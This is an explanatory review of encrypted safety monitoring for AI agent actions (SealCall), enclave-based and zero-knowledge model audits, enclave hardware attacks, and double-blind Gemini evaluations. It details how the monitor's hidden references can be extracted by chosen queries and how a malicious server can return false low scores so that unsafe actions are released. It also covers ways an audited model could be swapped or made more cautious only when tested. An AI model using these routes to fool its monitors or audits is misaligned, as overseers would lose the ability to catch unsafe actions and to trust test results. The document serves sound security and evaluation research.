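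2. The controller or the security company turns examples of unsafe actions into lists of numbers, called reference vectors. It encrypts them under the controller's public key and stores them on the server.

3. The agent proposes an action. The controller saves an exact copy and hashes details that identify the request, including a fresh random number and the expected state of the system.

4. The controller condenses the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into another vector. A text-embedding model supplies part of it by giving similar texts similar numbers. The rest describes the tool and where the details of the action came from. A trained program then reduces all this to a shorter vector, which the controller encrypts and sends to the server.

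5. The server calculates how similar the encrypted vector is to each encrypted reference. It returns the similarities without being able to read them.

6. The controller decrypts the similarities and compares the highest one with a threshold. If it reaches the threshold, the controller blocks the action. Otherwise the controller checks that neither the action nor the state of the system has changed, then releases the saved copy. If a result is late, repeated or unreadable, the action stays blocked.

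Luo and colleagues write the server's view of these messages as

V_S = (pk, evk, Enc(Θ), {Enc(z_t), c_t}_t),

where pk is the public key, evk the evaluation keys, Θ the reference vectors, z_t the vector for action t, and c_t the encrypted result. In words, the server has keys that cannot decrypt anything, a set of encrypted references, and an encrypted vector and result for each action. If the encryption is sound, the server could not tell the difference in practice if the controller replaced every vector with zeros.

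If a security company wrote the references, it already knows what they contain, so encrypting them protects them only from others, such as a thief who copies the server's files.

### How the server calculates a score

SealCall uses CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate calculations on lists of numbers. CKKS stores decimals as large whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.6 becomes 600 and 0.8 becomes 800. Their product is 480,000, and dividing by the scale gives 480, which stands for 0.48. Encryption adds random noise, so the decrypted result might be 481 instead. SealCall's scale is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, which makes these errors tiny.

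The score for an action with vector z is

s = max_j (z · p_j),

where p_1 to p_K are the K references. The dot in z · p_j means that the server multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The score is the highest of these sums, and the controller blocks the action if s is at least the threshold τ.

Suppose an action has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and there are two references, (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second is 0.8. The score is the larger of the two, 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.9 the controller blocks the action. The server does the multiplications and additions, which CKKS handles well. The controller finds the maximum and applies the threshold, since comparing encrypted numbers would take much more computation.

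Luo and colleagues also prove when the approximation cannot affect the decision. If no similarity is wrong by more than ε, the highest one is not wrong by more than ε either. The decision is then the same as it would be without encryption whenever

|s − τ| > ε.

The error can change the controller's decision only if the score is within ε of the threshold. If ε is 0.01, a true score of 0.96 comes out between 0.95 and 0.97, and the controller still blocks the action. But a true score of 0.905 could come out as 0.895, and the controller would release an action it should have blocked.

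### What the tests found

The main test used 1,252 proposed actions from two public collections of agent tasks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Of these, 717 were already labeled safe and 535 unsafe. Luo and colleagues kept related tasks together when they divided the data, so that SealCall could not be trained on one version of a task and tested on another. They had looked at the data while developing the method.

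F1 combines the share of blocked actions that were unsafe with the share of unsafe actions that were blocked. A perfect score is 1. SealCall averaged 0.840, while logistic regression scored 0.913 on the same input. Logistic regression is a simple method that gives each input number a weight and adds up the results. The error counts below are estimates based on the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates. The times come from one model per method.

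| Scoring method | Mean F1 | Safe actions blocked, of 717 | Unsafe actions released, of 535 | Encrypted scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall's references | 0.840 | 80 | 89 | 0.176 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 64 | 32 | 0.043 seconds |
| Support-vector machine | 0.905 | 37 | 62 | 15.3 seconds |

Logistic regression was more accurate and faster than SealCall. SealCall's advantage is that the controller can look up the unsafe example most similar to the proposed action, which may help explain why it blocked the action.

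Some of these scores may reflect shortcuts in the data. Luo and colleagues also tried a threshold chosen to block no more than 10% of the safe actions in a separate sample, which gave SealCall an F1 of 0.812. A logistic regression that relied on tool names scored 0.846 with a threshold chosen the same way, so a method can do well on this test without using much information about what the user allowed.

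Luo and colleagues tested that understanding with 80 constructed groups of four cases. Within a group, the proposed action and the history stayed the same, but the permission changed. For example, the instructions might allow the agent to email a certain person in two of the cases and forbid it in the other two. Neither SealCall nor logistic regression judged all four cases correctly in any group, whereas tossing a coin for each case would be expected to do so in about five groups. The cases contained the necessary information, because a simple program written for their fixed sentence patterns got them all right.

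This is a serious weakness for a system meant to catch an email to the wrong customer. SealCall performed better when only the wording changed. In a separate test of 100 tasks, it judged 78% correctly under all three wordings.

Encryption did not cause these mistakes. The encrypted and unencrypted calculations led to the same decision in all 760 records that Luo and colleagues compared. These records cover 380 queries, each with two formats for the server's response, and 502 of the records used SealCall's own scoring method. With the compact format, the largest error in the score was about 0.0000015.

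Encrypted scoring averaged 0.176 seconds for vectors of 256 numbers and 16 references. Preparing the text took longer, and the whole check averaged 0.663 seconds. Without encryption, scoring took about 19 microseconds.

The client and server ran in one process on one computer, so these times exclude network delays. Sending the encrypted query and compact response, about 0.46 megabytes in total, would add nearly 0.2 seconds at 20 megabits per second. The server's part of the program did not have the decryption key, but the test could not show that the key would be safe from a separate, hostile server. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, explains that demonstrations of this kind, including his own, have no real boundary between the parties because they share a process, so one party's code may be able to reach another's secrets.

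### Recovering the hidden references

The controller can work out the server's references by choosing what to send. Suppose a hidden reference is (0.8, 0.6). The controller encrypts and sends (1, 0), and the similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, the first number in the reference. It then sends (0, 1) and gets back 0.6, the second number.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge this leak but do not say how many queries it would take. The configuration they measured has 256 numbers per reference, and each query returns a similarity for all 16 references, so 256 queries are enough to recover all 4,096 numbers. At 0.176 seconds per query, this takes about 45 seconds.

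The server cannot block these queries by their content because it cannot read them. Even if it could read them, the controller could use ordinary-looking vectors instead. Each similarity gives one equation in the reference's numbers, so 256 sufficiently different vectors give enough equations to solve for all of them.

The recovered numbers are not the original text, but Luo and colleagues cite research showing that embeddings can reveal much of the text they came from. They did not test this on SealCall's vectors, which go through a further trained step.

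Narasimhan demonstrates the same attack on a different system. A hospital sends encrypted test results to a laboratory and gets back an encrypted risk score, which the laboratory computes by multiplying four measurements by secret weights and adding a secret constant. The hospital first sends four zeros, which reveals the constant. It then sends a 1 in each position in turn and subtracts the constant from each result to get the weights. These five queries recovered the laboratory's whole model to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³.

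The same attack would work on the logistic regression that outperformed SealCall. The regression took 1,150 numbers as input in the measured configuration, so 1,151 queries would recover every weight and the constant.

Narasimhan considers several defences. The server could add noise to the results, but this makes them less accurate. It could limit the number of queries, but a limit below 256 would be impractical for a service that has to check an agent's every action. Several parties could share the decryption key, but this would not help if they routinely approved every request. More complicated scoring rules make the attack harder without ruling it out.

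The server could also return only the final verdict, which would reveal much less per query, but it would then have to find the highest similarity and apply the threshold under encryption. Luo and colleagues leave this protection to other protocols because SealCall trusts the controller with the references.

Letting the controller hold the decryption key weakens the case for encrypting the calculation. If the controller is allowed to know the references, the security company could send them to it. The 16 references would fit in about 16 kilobytes, and the controller could then score each action itself in microseconds without showing anything to the server. Luo and colleagues argue that the company adds value by maintaining the references and running the service, but it could send updated references too. The encrypted calculation makes more sense when the scoring is too demanding for the controller's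 computer, or when the references must stay secret from the controller, which SealCall does not ensure.

### Conditions for confidentiality

The controller must generate the keys correctly and keep the decryption key from the server. It must also not collude with the server, since anyone with the key can decrypt every message the server has stored.

Confidentiality also depends on a fixed public layout and timetable, because the server can see the size of each vector, the number of references and the time of each request. If the controller sent larger vectors for emails than for calendar entries, the server could tell the two apart without decrypting anything. The agent's later actions might also reveal the decision, for instance if the server can see that an email went out.

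The server must also be semi-honest, because a malicious server could encrypt a false low score and send it back, and the controller would release a dangerous action. SealCall's hashes tie a result to a particular request but do not prove that the server calculated it correctly.

A malicious server may also threaten the key. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains that decrypting a specially malformed message can produce part of the secret key instead of an ordinary result. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows that under certain conditions a server can recover a CKKS key just by seeing which results the client accepts. Nobody has established whether SealCall meets those conditions.

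*Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins* (Litchev and Ouyang, 2026) addresses this risk in a system for searching an encrypted database. Only the data's owner holds the decryption key. A protected program on the server calculates the results and can sign only complete results of the approved calculation. The owner checks the signature before decrypting anything.

The owner also allows at most one decryption attempt per query, even if it fails. If the database has changed since the owner sent the query, the owner discards the result, because a correct calculation on old data does not justify releasing an answer now. This design can tolerate a malicious host, but it still relies on the security of the program and its signing key. Litchev and Ouyang suggest protecting them with attested hardware or replacing the signature with a proof of correct calculation.

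### If the encrypted items were test queries

Luo and colleagues did not apply SealCall to test queries, so how well its conditions would carry over is a matter of inference.

SealCall would do little to hide an auditor's questions from a developer who held the decryption key. Suppose an auditor wants to check whether a developer's training data contains text similar to its private questions. The auditor stores encrypted vectors of the questions on a server as SealCall's references, and the developer, acting as the controller, compares its training texts with them. The developer could recover the question vectors by the method described above, or decrypt them directly if it obtained the server's files. If the auditor held the key instead and the developer ran the server, the auditor could recover the vectors of the training texts.

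For an actual model test, the auditor could act as the controller and hold the key, while the developer acted as the server and ran its model on the encrypted questions. The auditor would still need to isolate the key. Collusion would be less of a concern because no separate party would hold the key.

An independent controller could hold the decryption key so that the auditor saw only the final score. The controller could decrypt the questions and responses, and could leak the whole test if it colluded with the developer. It would resemble the third party in TRUCE, but would not need the model's weights. It could also release cohorts of questions in stages, or hand over data only after checking an enclave's attestation.

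A fixed layout would be harder to maintain with text than with SealCall's equal-sized vectors. The developer would see how many questions there were and might infer their lengths. The auditor could pad every question to the same length, and the model would have to produce the same number of tokens each time so that the length of a response revealed nothing. Both precautions would require more computation.

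The semi-honest assumption would be the hardest to defend, because encryption does not stop a developer from switching to a more cautious model. SealCall's release checks could still help, because the auditor could tie each score to a particular model version and question set. The developer could not then present an old score as the result for a new version.

SealCall keeps decrypted scores with the controller, which largely avoids the risk that publishing results could expose the key. Li and Micciancio (2020) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that someone who sees both the encrypted and decrypted results of a CKKS calculation may be able to recover the key, because the small errors in the results contain information about it. According to *Making CKKS More Secure*, a guide from the makers of the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, ordinary CKKS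 security is not enough when decrypted results go to people who are not fully trusted.

In a model test, the developer would already have the encrypted responses. If the auditor sent back the exact decrypted numbers to settle a dispute over grading, the developer might be able to work out the key and read every question encrypted under it. A rounded overall score would reveal much less. If the auditor used a new key for each cohort, a recovered key would expose only that cohort's questions.

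SealCall's speed would not carry over to an encrypted test of a large language model. Each check in the measured configuration requires 4,096 multiplications of vector entries, whereas a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, about 1.7 million times as many. The model also needs steps that CKKS can only approximate with many additions and multiplications. The measured 0.176 seconds is therefore evidence that encrypted similarity scoring is practical at a small scale, but it is almost no help in estimating how long such a test would take.

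## Proving which model and which test were run in Attestable Audits

Even when a test stays secret, customers cannot tell whether its score belongs to the model they are using, or whether the developer has quoted a score from an easier test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check both. A secure enclave runs the test and signs a report that ties the score to one model and one test. When customers use the model, another enclave confirms that its hash matches the audited model's.

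### The protocol

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset. The developer sees neither.

2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first sends it to an enclave that *quantises* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This enclave hashes the original and the smaller copy and signs the two hashes together. It then returns the smaller copy, still encrypted, to the developer.

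3. A new enclave starts for the audit and creates a fresh pair of keys. It includes the public key in its attestation report, which the developer and the auditor check before they encrypt their files for this enclave.

4. The enclave runs the audit code on the model inside a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps either side's files from tampering with the rest of the program. The audit code produces a single overall result.

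5. The enclave hashes the model and the audit material, signs a report that links them to the result, and publishes both in a transparency log, a public record in which outsiders can detect later changes. Then it shuts down.

6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave. This one fetches the audit reports from the log and stops if the model's hash does not match. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the response with a signed report that names the model, the prompt, the response and the audit score.

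Neither side ever holds the enclave's private key. The developer and the auditor both learn the score and the hashes. The developer cannot read the audit code, so it must rely on the sandbox and the single result to prevent that code from copying out the weights.

The paper's text and pseudocode differ on step 5. In the text, the signed report covers the result, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the audit material and publishes the result separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would let someone replace the result without invalidating the signature. Adding the result to the signed data would fix this.

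### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

Step 6 requires the most from the developer, which has to serve its customers from enclaves as well as run the audit in one. The developer could still serve some customers from ordinary servers. Those customers would get no signed report, but they would notice only if they expected one.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the developer's standing instructions or safety filters. Unless these are part of the software the chip measures, the developer could pass the audit with a strict filter and remove it afterward.

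Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer deploy the full model and present the audit of a smaller, quantised copy as a valid approximation. The signed report proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. A developer could in principle train a model that becomes more cautious when quantised.

The log may also help expose selective reporting. The audit enclave publishes its first report before anyone uploads a file, so an audit that starts and never produces a score leaves a record. But the machine's operator controls its network connection and could block a bad score from being published. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that block communication.

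### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave product, and tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had to run the model on ordinary processors because they used Nitro Enclaves, and they reduced its weights from 16 bits to 4 to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, a few of which try to provoke toxic replies).

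| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

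At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics chip. Most of this difference comes from using ordinary processors instead of the graphics chip. With the same number of cores, the enclave slowed the model by only 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip is for the processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the table lists about 48 times the cost of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about 5 times. That may be too pessimistic, since TRUCE measured only about 1% extra running time for a 7-billion-parameter model on such a chip.

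The enclave had no clear effect on the scores. The three 4-bit runs differ by up to 4 points on MMLU, but with 500 questions two runs could differ by about 6 points by chance alone. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave run, though part of that gap may come from how unreadable answers were counted. The paper's text gives two figures for the 16-bit model, 54.6% and 58.9%, and gives the enclave run 57.4% when unreadable answers are excluded. If the 58.9% also excludes them, the gap would be 3.2 points with unreadable answers counted and 1.5 points without.

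The prototype shows that the procedure works on a small model, but all three benchmarks were public, so no secret questions were at risk.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A developer can also prove which model earned a score without special hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, convert the model into a circuit, a fixed list of simple operations on whole numbers. The developer runs the test as usual. For each question x and response y, it then builds a proof of the statement

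"I know weights W with hash h such that f(x, W) = y,"

where f is the model's calculation. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, although the proof does reveal the general type of architecture.

The developer can publish all these proofs, which reveals every response to the public. Or it can build one more proof that the others are valid and that the score follows from them, and publish only the score.

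Customers can use the same hash later. If a customer doubts a response, the developer has to prove that a model with hash h produced it. Responses can go out immediately and the proofs can follow. Suppose a developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests. Sixty random challenges would include at least one of those requests with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

These proofs were very slow in 2024. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. A proof for a single token took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. At that rate, a thousand multiple-choice questions would take 32 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took 2.7 seconds.

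The developer still sees the questions, because building a proof requires the weights and every intermediate number in the calculation. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, where the developer publishes a hash of the test and proves a score on it, but this hides the questions only from the public. They also point out that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself, although it could show whether a new model beats an old one. The auditor and the developer could in theory build the proof jointly through multi-party computation, but this would combine two methods that each require heavy computation.

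### Proofs about the training data

A proof of the score cannot show whether the developer trained on the test. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called ZkAudit.

In the first stage, the developer publishes a hash of every training example and uses public random numbers to fix the order of training. It proves, one batch at a time, that it trained on those examples, then publishes a hash of the final weights. In the second stage, an auditor sends the developer a function F. The developer calculates F(data, weights), publishes the answer, and proves that it used the data and weights that match the published hashes.

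One audit in Attestable Audits checks whether any training image resembles a copyright holder's image. An auditor could use a similar function to look for test questions in the training data, but the developer would receive the questions as part of F. This check therefore suits a cohort of questions that the auditor has already retired.

| Audit | What the developer's system does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
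| Whether it ranks an item unfairly low, to within 5 percentage points | Recommends films | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Recommends films | $10.59 |
| Whether training images resemble protected ones | Classifies flowers | $108 |
| How its results change after retraining on altered inputs | Recommends films | $8,456 |

The first two audits use random samples. To estimate a share to within ε, with a chance δ of missing by more, the standard bound requires

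n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. The samples of 600 and 14,979 match this formula with δ = 10%. Five times the precision requires 25 times as many samples, which explains the difference in cost.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 audit with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison understates what the method would cost a modern AI company, because their recommender covered only 3,706 films and 6,040 users. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the data.

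*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, committing to the weights took roughly half an hour, and proving the operations the method covers took another 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge. A full training run uses far more than 512 tokens.

### How large a model the proofs can cover

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), which adapts Attestable Audits to the review of grant applications, still called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but newer systems cast doubt on that.

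An earlier system, zkLLM, proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that proving a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as the run itself.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system for models with about 30 billion parameters and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token.

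| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 0.00025 billion parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token of the response. At the speed Solberg gives, a thousand multiple-choice questions would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 chip if each fits within 1,024 tokens. FlashProve does not check whether the developer chose words at random in the agreed way, and it cannot detect when the developer cuts a response short.

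Sable checks the whole response, including where it stops. A 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, so a test with as many prompts as AILuminate's official set would cost at most about $770 if every exchange fits within that length. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and two tests of that size would exceed that number. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

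The proofs in both systems cover a whole-number version of the model, because they cannot easily handle the rounded decimals that chips normally use. In Sable, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two common benchmarks. For the proof to apply to the product, the developer would have to sell the whole-number version.

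Song (2026), an independent researcher, makes this objection in *FlashProve-Next* and proposes proving random samples of the ordinary calculation instead, with an allowance for rounding. With the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. This may be good enough to catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, but it is a poor basis for a safety test, where a few altered words can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Song reports that a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of the model's layers. It was applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run.

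*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that need lasting evidence, and enclaves for parties willing to trust the hardware. An auditor with secret questions has another reason to prefer enclaves, because using the proofs means giving the developer those questions.

### Weaknesses in enclave hardware

Trusting the hardware has become harder to justify. Chipmakers assure customers that an enclave protects data even if an attacker controls the server's operating system (Wombatech, 2025), but researchers have found ways around this protection. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of SEV-SNP, AMD's enclave technology. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted model weights. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that let attackers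 load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, under SEV-SNP.

Four other findings concern the computer's memory. Intel's enclave products are called SGX and TDX, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Finding | Assumption it breaks | Physical access | Products affected | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | The operator cannot tamper with protected memory | Usually, but briefly | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD released firmware updates |
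| Battering RAM (2025) | Encrypted memory is safe from someone at the machine | Yes | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the protection they offer |
| WireTap (2025) | The attestation key stays secret | Yes | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel gave the same reply |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The attestation key stays secret, even on newer machines | Yes | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA's graphics-chip enclaves indirectly | Intel and AMD plan no fix |

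The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying they extracted keys from fully updated machines in trusted status. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. NVIDIA's declared protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on noze's company blog.

The vendors' position is reasonable for customers who mainly worry about hackers on the internet, but it is less reassuring in an audit, where one side or a close partner may own the building that houses the machine. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers in their threat model and say that memory encryption keeps them out. TEE.fail, published a few months later, undermines that claim for the Intel and AMD products they name as alternatives to Nitro. Its published results also cover NVIDIA but not Nitro Enclaves,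 where both sides have to trust Amazon instead.

### Why a stolen attestation key also exposes the data

A chip signs its reports with a secret attestation key. Anyone who steals the key can sign a report of a score that no model achieved, and the signature will pass every check.

The theft also threatens secrecy, because both sides rely on these reports to decide where to send their files. Suppose a dishonest operator has the attestation key from one machine. The operator creates a pair of encryption keys on an ordinary computer and signs a report stating that they belong to an enclave running the approved audit program. The auditor finds that the signature and hashes are correct and encrypts its 1,000 questions with the public key in the report. The operator can then decrypt the questions with the matching private key. The operator could obtain the developer's weights in the same way.

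SecurityWeek reports that, on systems that use NVIDIA's technology, a stolen key also lets attackers run AI work without any enclave protection. An auditor could therefore receive a valid report for a graphics chip that isn't protecting the work.

Files that the two sides sent to a genuine enclave before the theft remain safe from a thief who has only the attestation key, because each enclave creates its own decryption key. Old scores are harder to defend, because once people know the key was stolen, they can no longer tell genuine reports from forged ones, except for those that a log recorded before the theft. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after it discovers the theft.

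Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then need to break all of them, but a thief who wants the questions or the weights would need to break only one. If each of two enclaves independently had a 10% chance of being broken, the chance of a forged score would fall from 10% to 1%, while the chance of a leak would rise from 10% to 19%.

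An enclave could instead build a zero-knowledge proof while it runs the test. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still expose the files, but would need more than the key to forge a score for a model and test that both sides had already committed to. At Sable's speed, building the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

A cheaper precaution is to put the machine where neither the developer nor the auditor can reach it. The Gemini test lacked this protection, since Google owned both the model and the cloud.

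## Double-blind evaluations in secure enclaves, from GPT-2 to Gemini

Schnabl and colleagues ran a public model on public questions, so their test put no secrets at risk and could not show whether developers and auditors would trust an enclave with real ones. OpenMined's software has supported two rounds of tests aimed at that question. In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using public stand-ins for their secrets. In 2026, two outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google model on private prompts. The participants call this a *double-blind evaluation* because the evaluator does not see the model's weights and the developer does not see the prompts.

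### The 2024 rehearsal

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the rehearsal in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, instead of one of its own, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential questions.

Each organisation ran a Datasite, a server that is part of OpenMined's PySyft software. It held the "private" file and a *mock*, an invented file in the same format. A mock of a biology test, for example, might have the same columns as the real one but made-up questions. A researcher could use the mocks to write and debug the evaluation without accessing the real model or questions.

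The researcher then submitted the code with policies that fixed its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. People at both organisations read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The Datasites sent their files to the enclave only after these approvals. The enclave was a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. It ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. Both sides could also read a log of everything that happened in the project.

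This hid the weights and the questions but not much else, since Anthropic had to read the evaluation code to approve it and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, and the participants spent the rest reaching agreement.

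The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but not that they would do so with anything valuable. Anyone could download GPT-2 and CAMEL-bio, so nobody had to decide whether the enclave was safe enough for a real secret. A leak would have done no harm and might have gone unnoticed. The trial's five questions were also far too few to measure what a model can do.

### The partners in the Gemini tests

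The 2026 tests evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that argues for outside audits of leading AI companies, ran the first test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own test.

| | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI's test | Singapore's test |
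|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Unused AILuminate prompts | Prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Source of the questions | Public | MLCommons | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Real secrets at risk | None | Weights and prompts | Weights and prompts |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google | Google |

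AVERI drew its prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under confidentiality agreements. AVERI's representatives sat on the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards and the criteria for a violation, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely with those groups.

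In *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical paper on the tests, Trask and colleagues say that the prompts came from version 1.0 of the benchmark, but elsewhere they say that the hazards and criteria belong to version 1.4. AVERI may have applied newer criteria to older prompts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### From starting the enclave to delivering the results

PySyft's procedure for a double-blind evaluation has seven steps.

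1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the auditor gathers its prompts and evaluation code.

2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. This side can turn the enclave off, but PySyft gives it no other special power.

3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed attestation report and checks it.

4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if they use a standard interface, such as one that takes text and returns text.

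5. Each side uploads its private files and its code over an encrypted connection. It can black out parts of the code that it wants to keep secret.

6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, along with a signed confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations. It then approves or rejects the code.

7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted it. The parties then shut the enclave down.

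In the 2024 rehearsal, the private files moved only after both sides had approved the code. Here the files go into the enclave first, so both sides rely on PySyft not to use the files until both have approved the code. That is one reason for them to check at step 3 that the enclave is running the real PySyft.

For AVERI's test, the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with a single H100 chip and an Intel processor whose TDX technology encrypts the memory. Google streamed in the full, uncompressed weights and ran the model with its own server software. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff graded.

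The general design sends the evaluator only overall scores, but AVERI received the individual responses because it graded them itself. This avoided putting a grading program in the enclave, although it also let AVERI learn more about the model than a single score would have.

### What AVERI and Google learned

Carly Tryens of AVERI published an account of the pilot on August 27, 2026. According to MINT Research's summary, only AVERI decrypted and graded the responses. Google then received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, but nobody published a safety score.

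Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts AVERI used or any results from Singapore's test, so the public cannot learn from the tests how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. Even if AVERI's violation rate became public, readers would need the number of prompts to know how precise it was. The rate would also not be an official AILuminate grade, since MLCommons uses its own evaluator and a much larger set of prompts.

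The tests show that Google was willing to put proprietary weights into an enclave alongside an outsider's code, and that two outside organisations were willing to send private prompts there. The 2024 trial had not shown either. AVERI may also be able to reuse the same prompts, provided that its report to Google did not reveal too much about them. If it had sent them through Google's API, it would have had to retire them.

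An auditor's independence depends on its funding as well as on secrecy. When someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for the audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for it. MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free API use from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind.

### Why the data waits for a match

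An attestation report has to cover several layers of software, including the firmware that starts the machine, an operating system, a program that manages containers (packaged applications) and finally PySyft itself. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. A common way to combine these measurements is a running hash,

m_i = H(m_{i−1}, H(layer_i)),

where H is the hash function and m_i is the value after layer i. If someone alters the operating system, its hash changes, and so does every value after it. The altered system cannot cover this up, because the layer before it recorded the hash before the altered system began to run.

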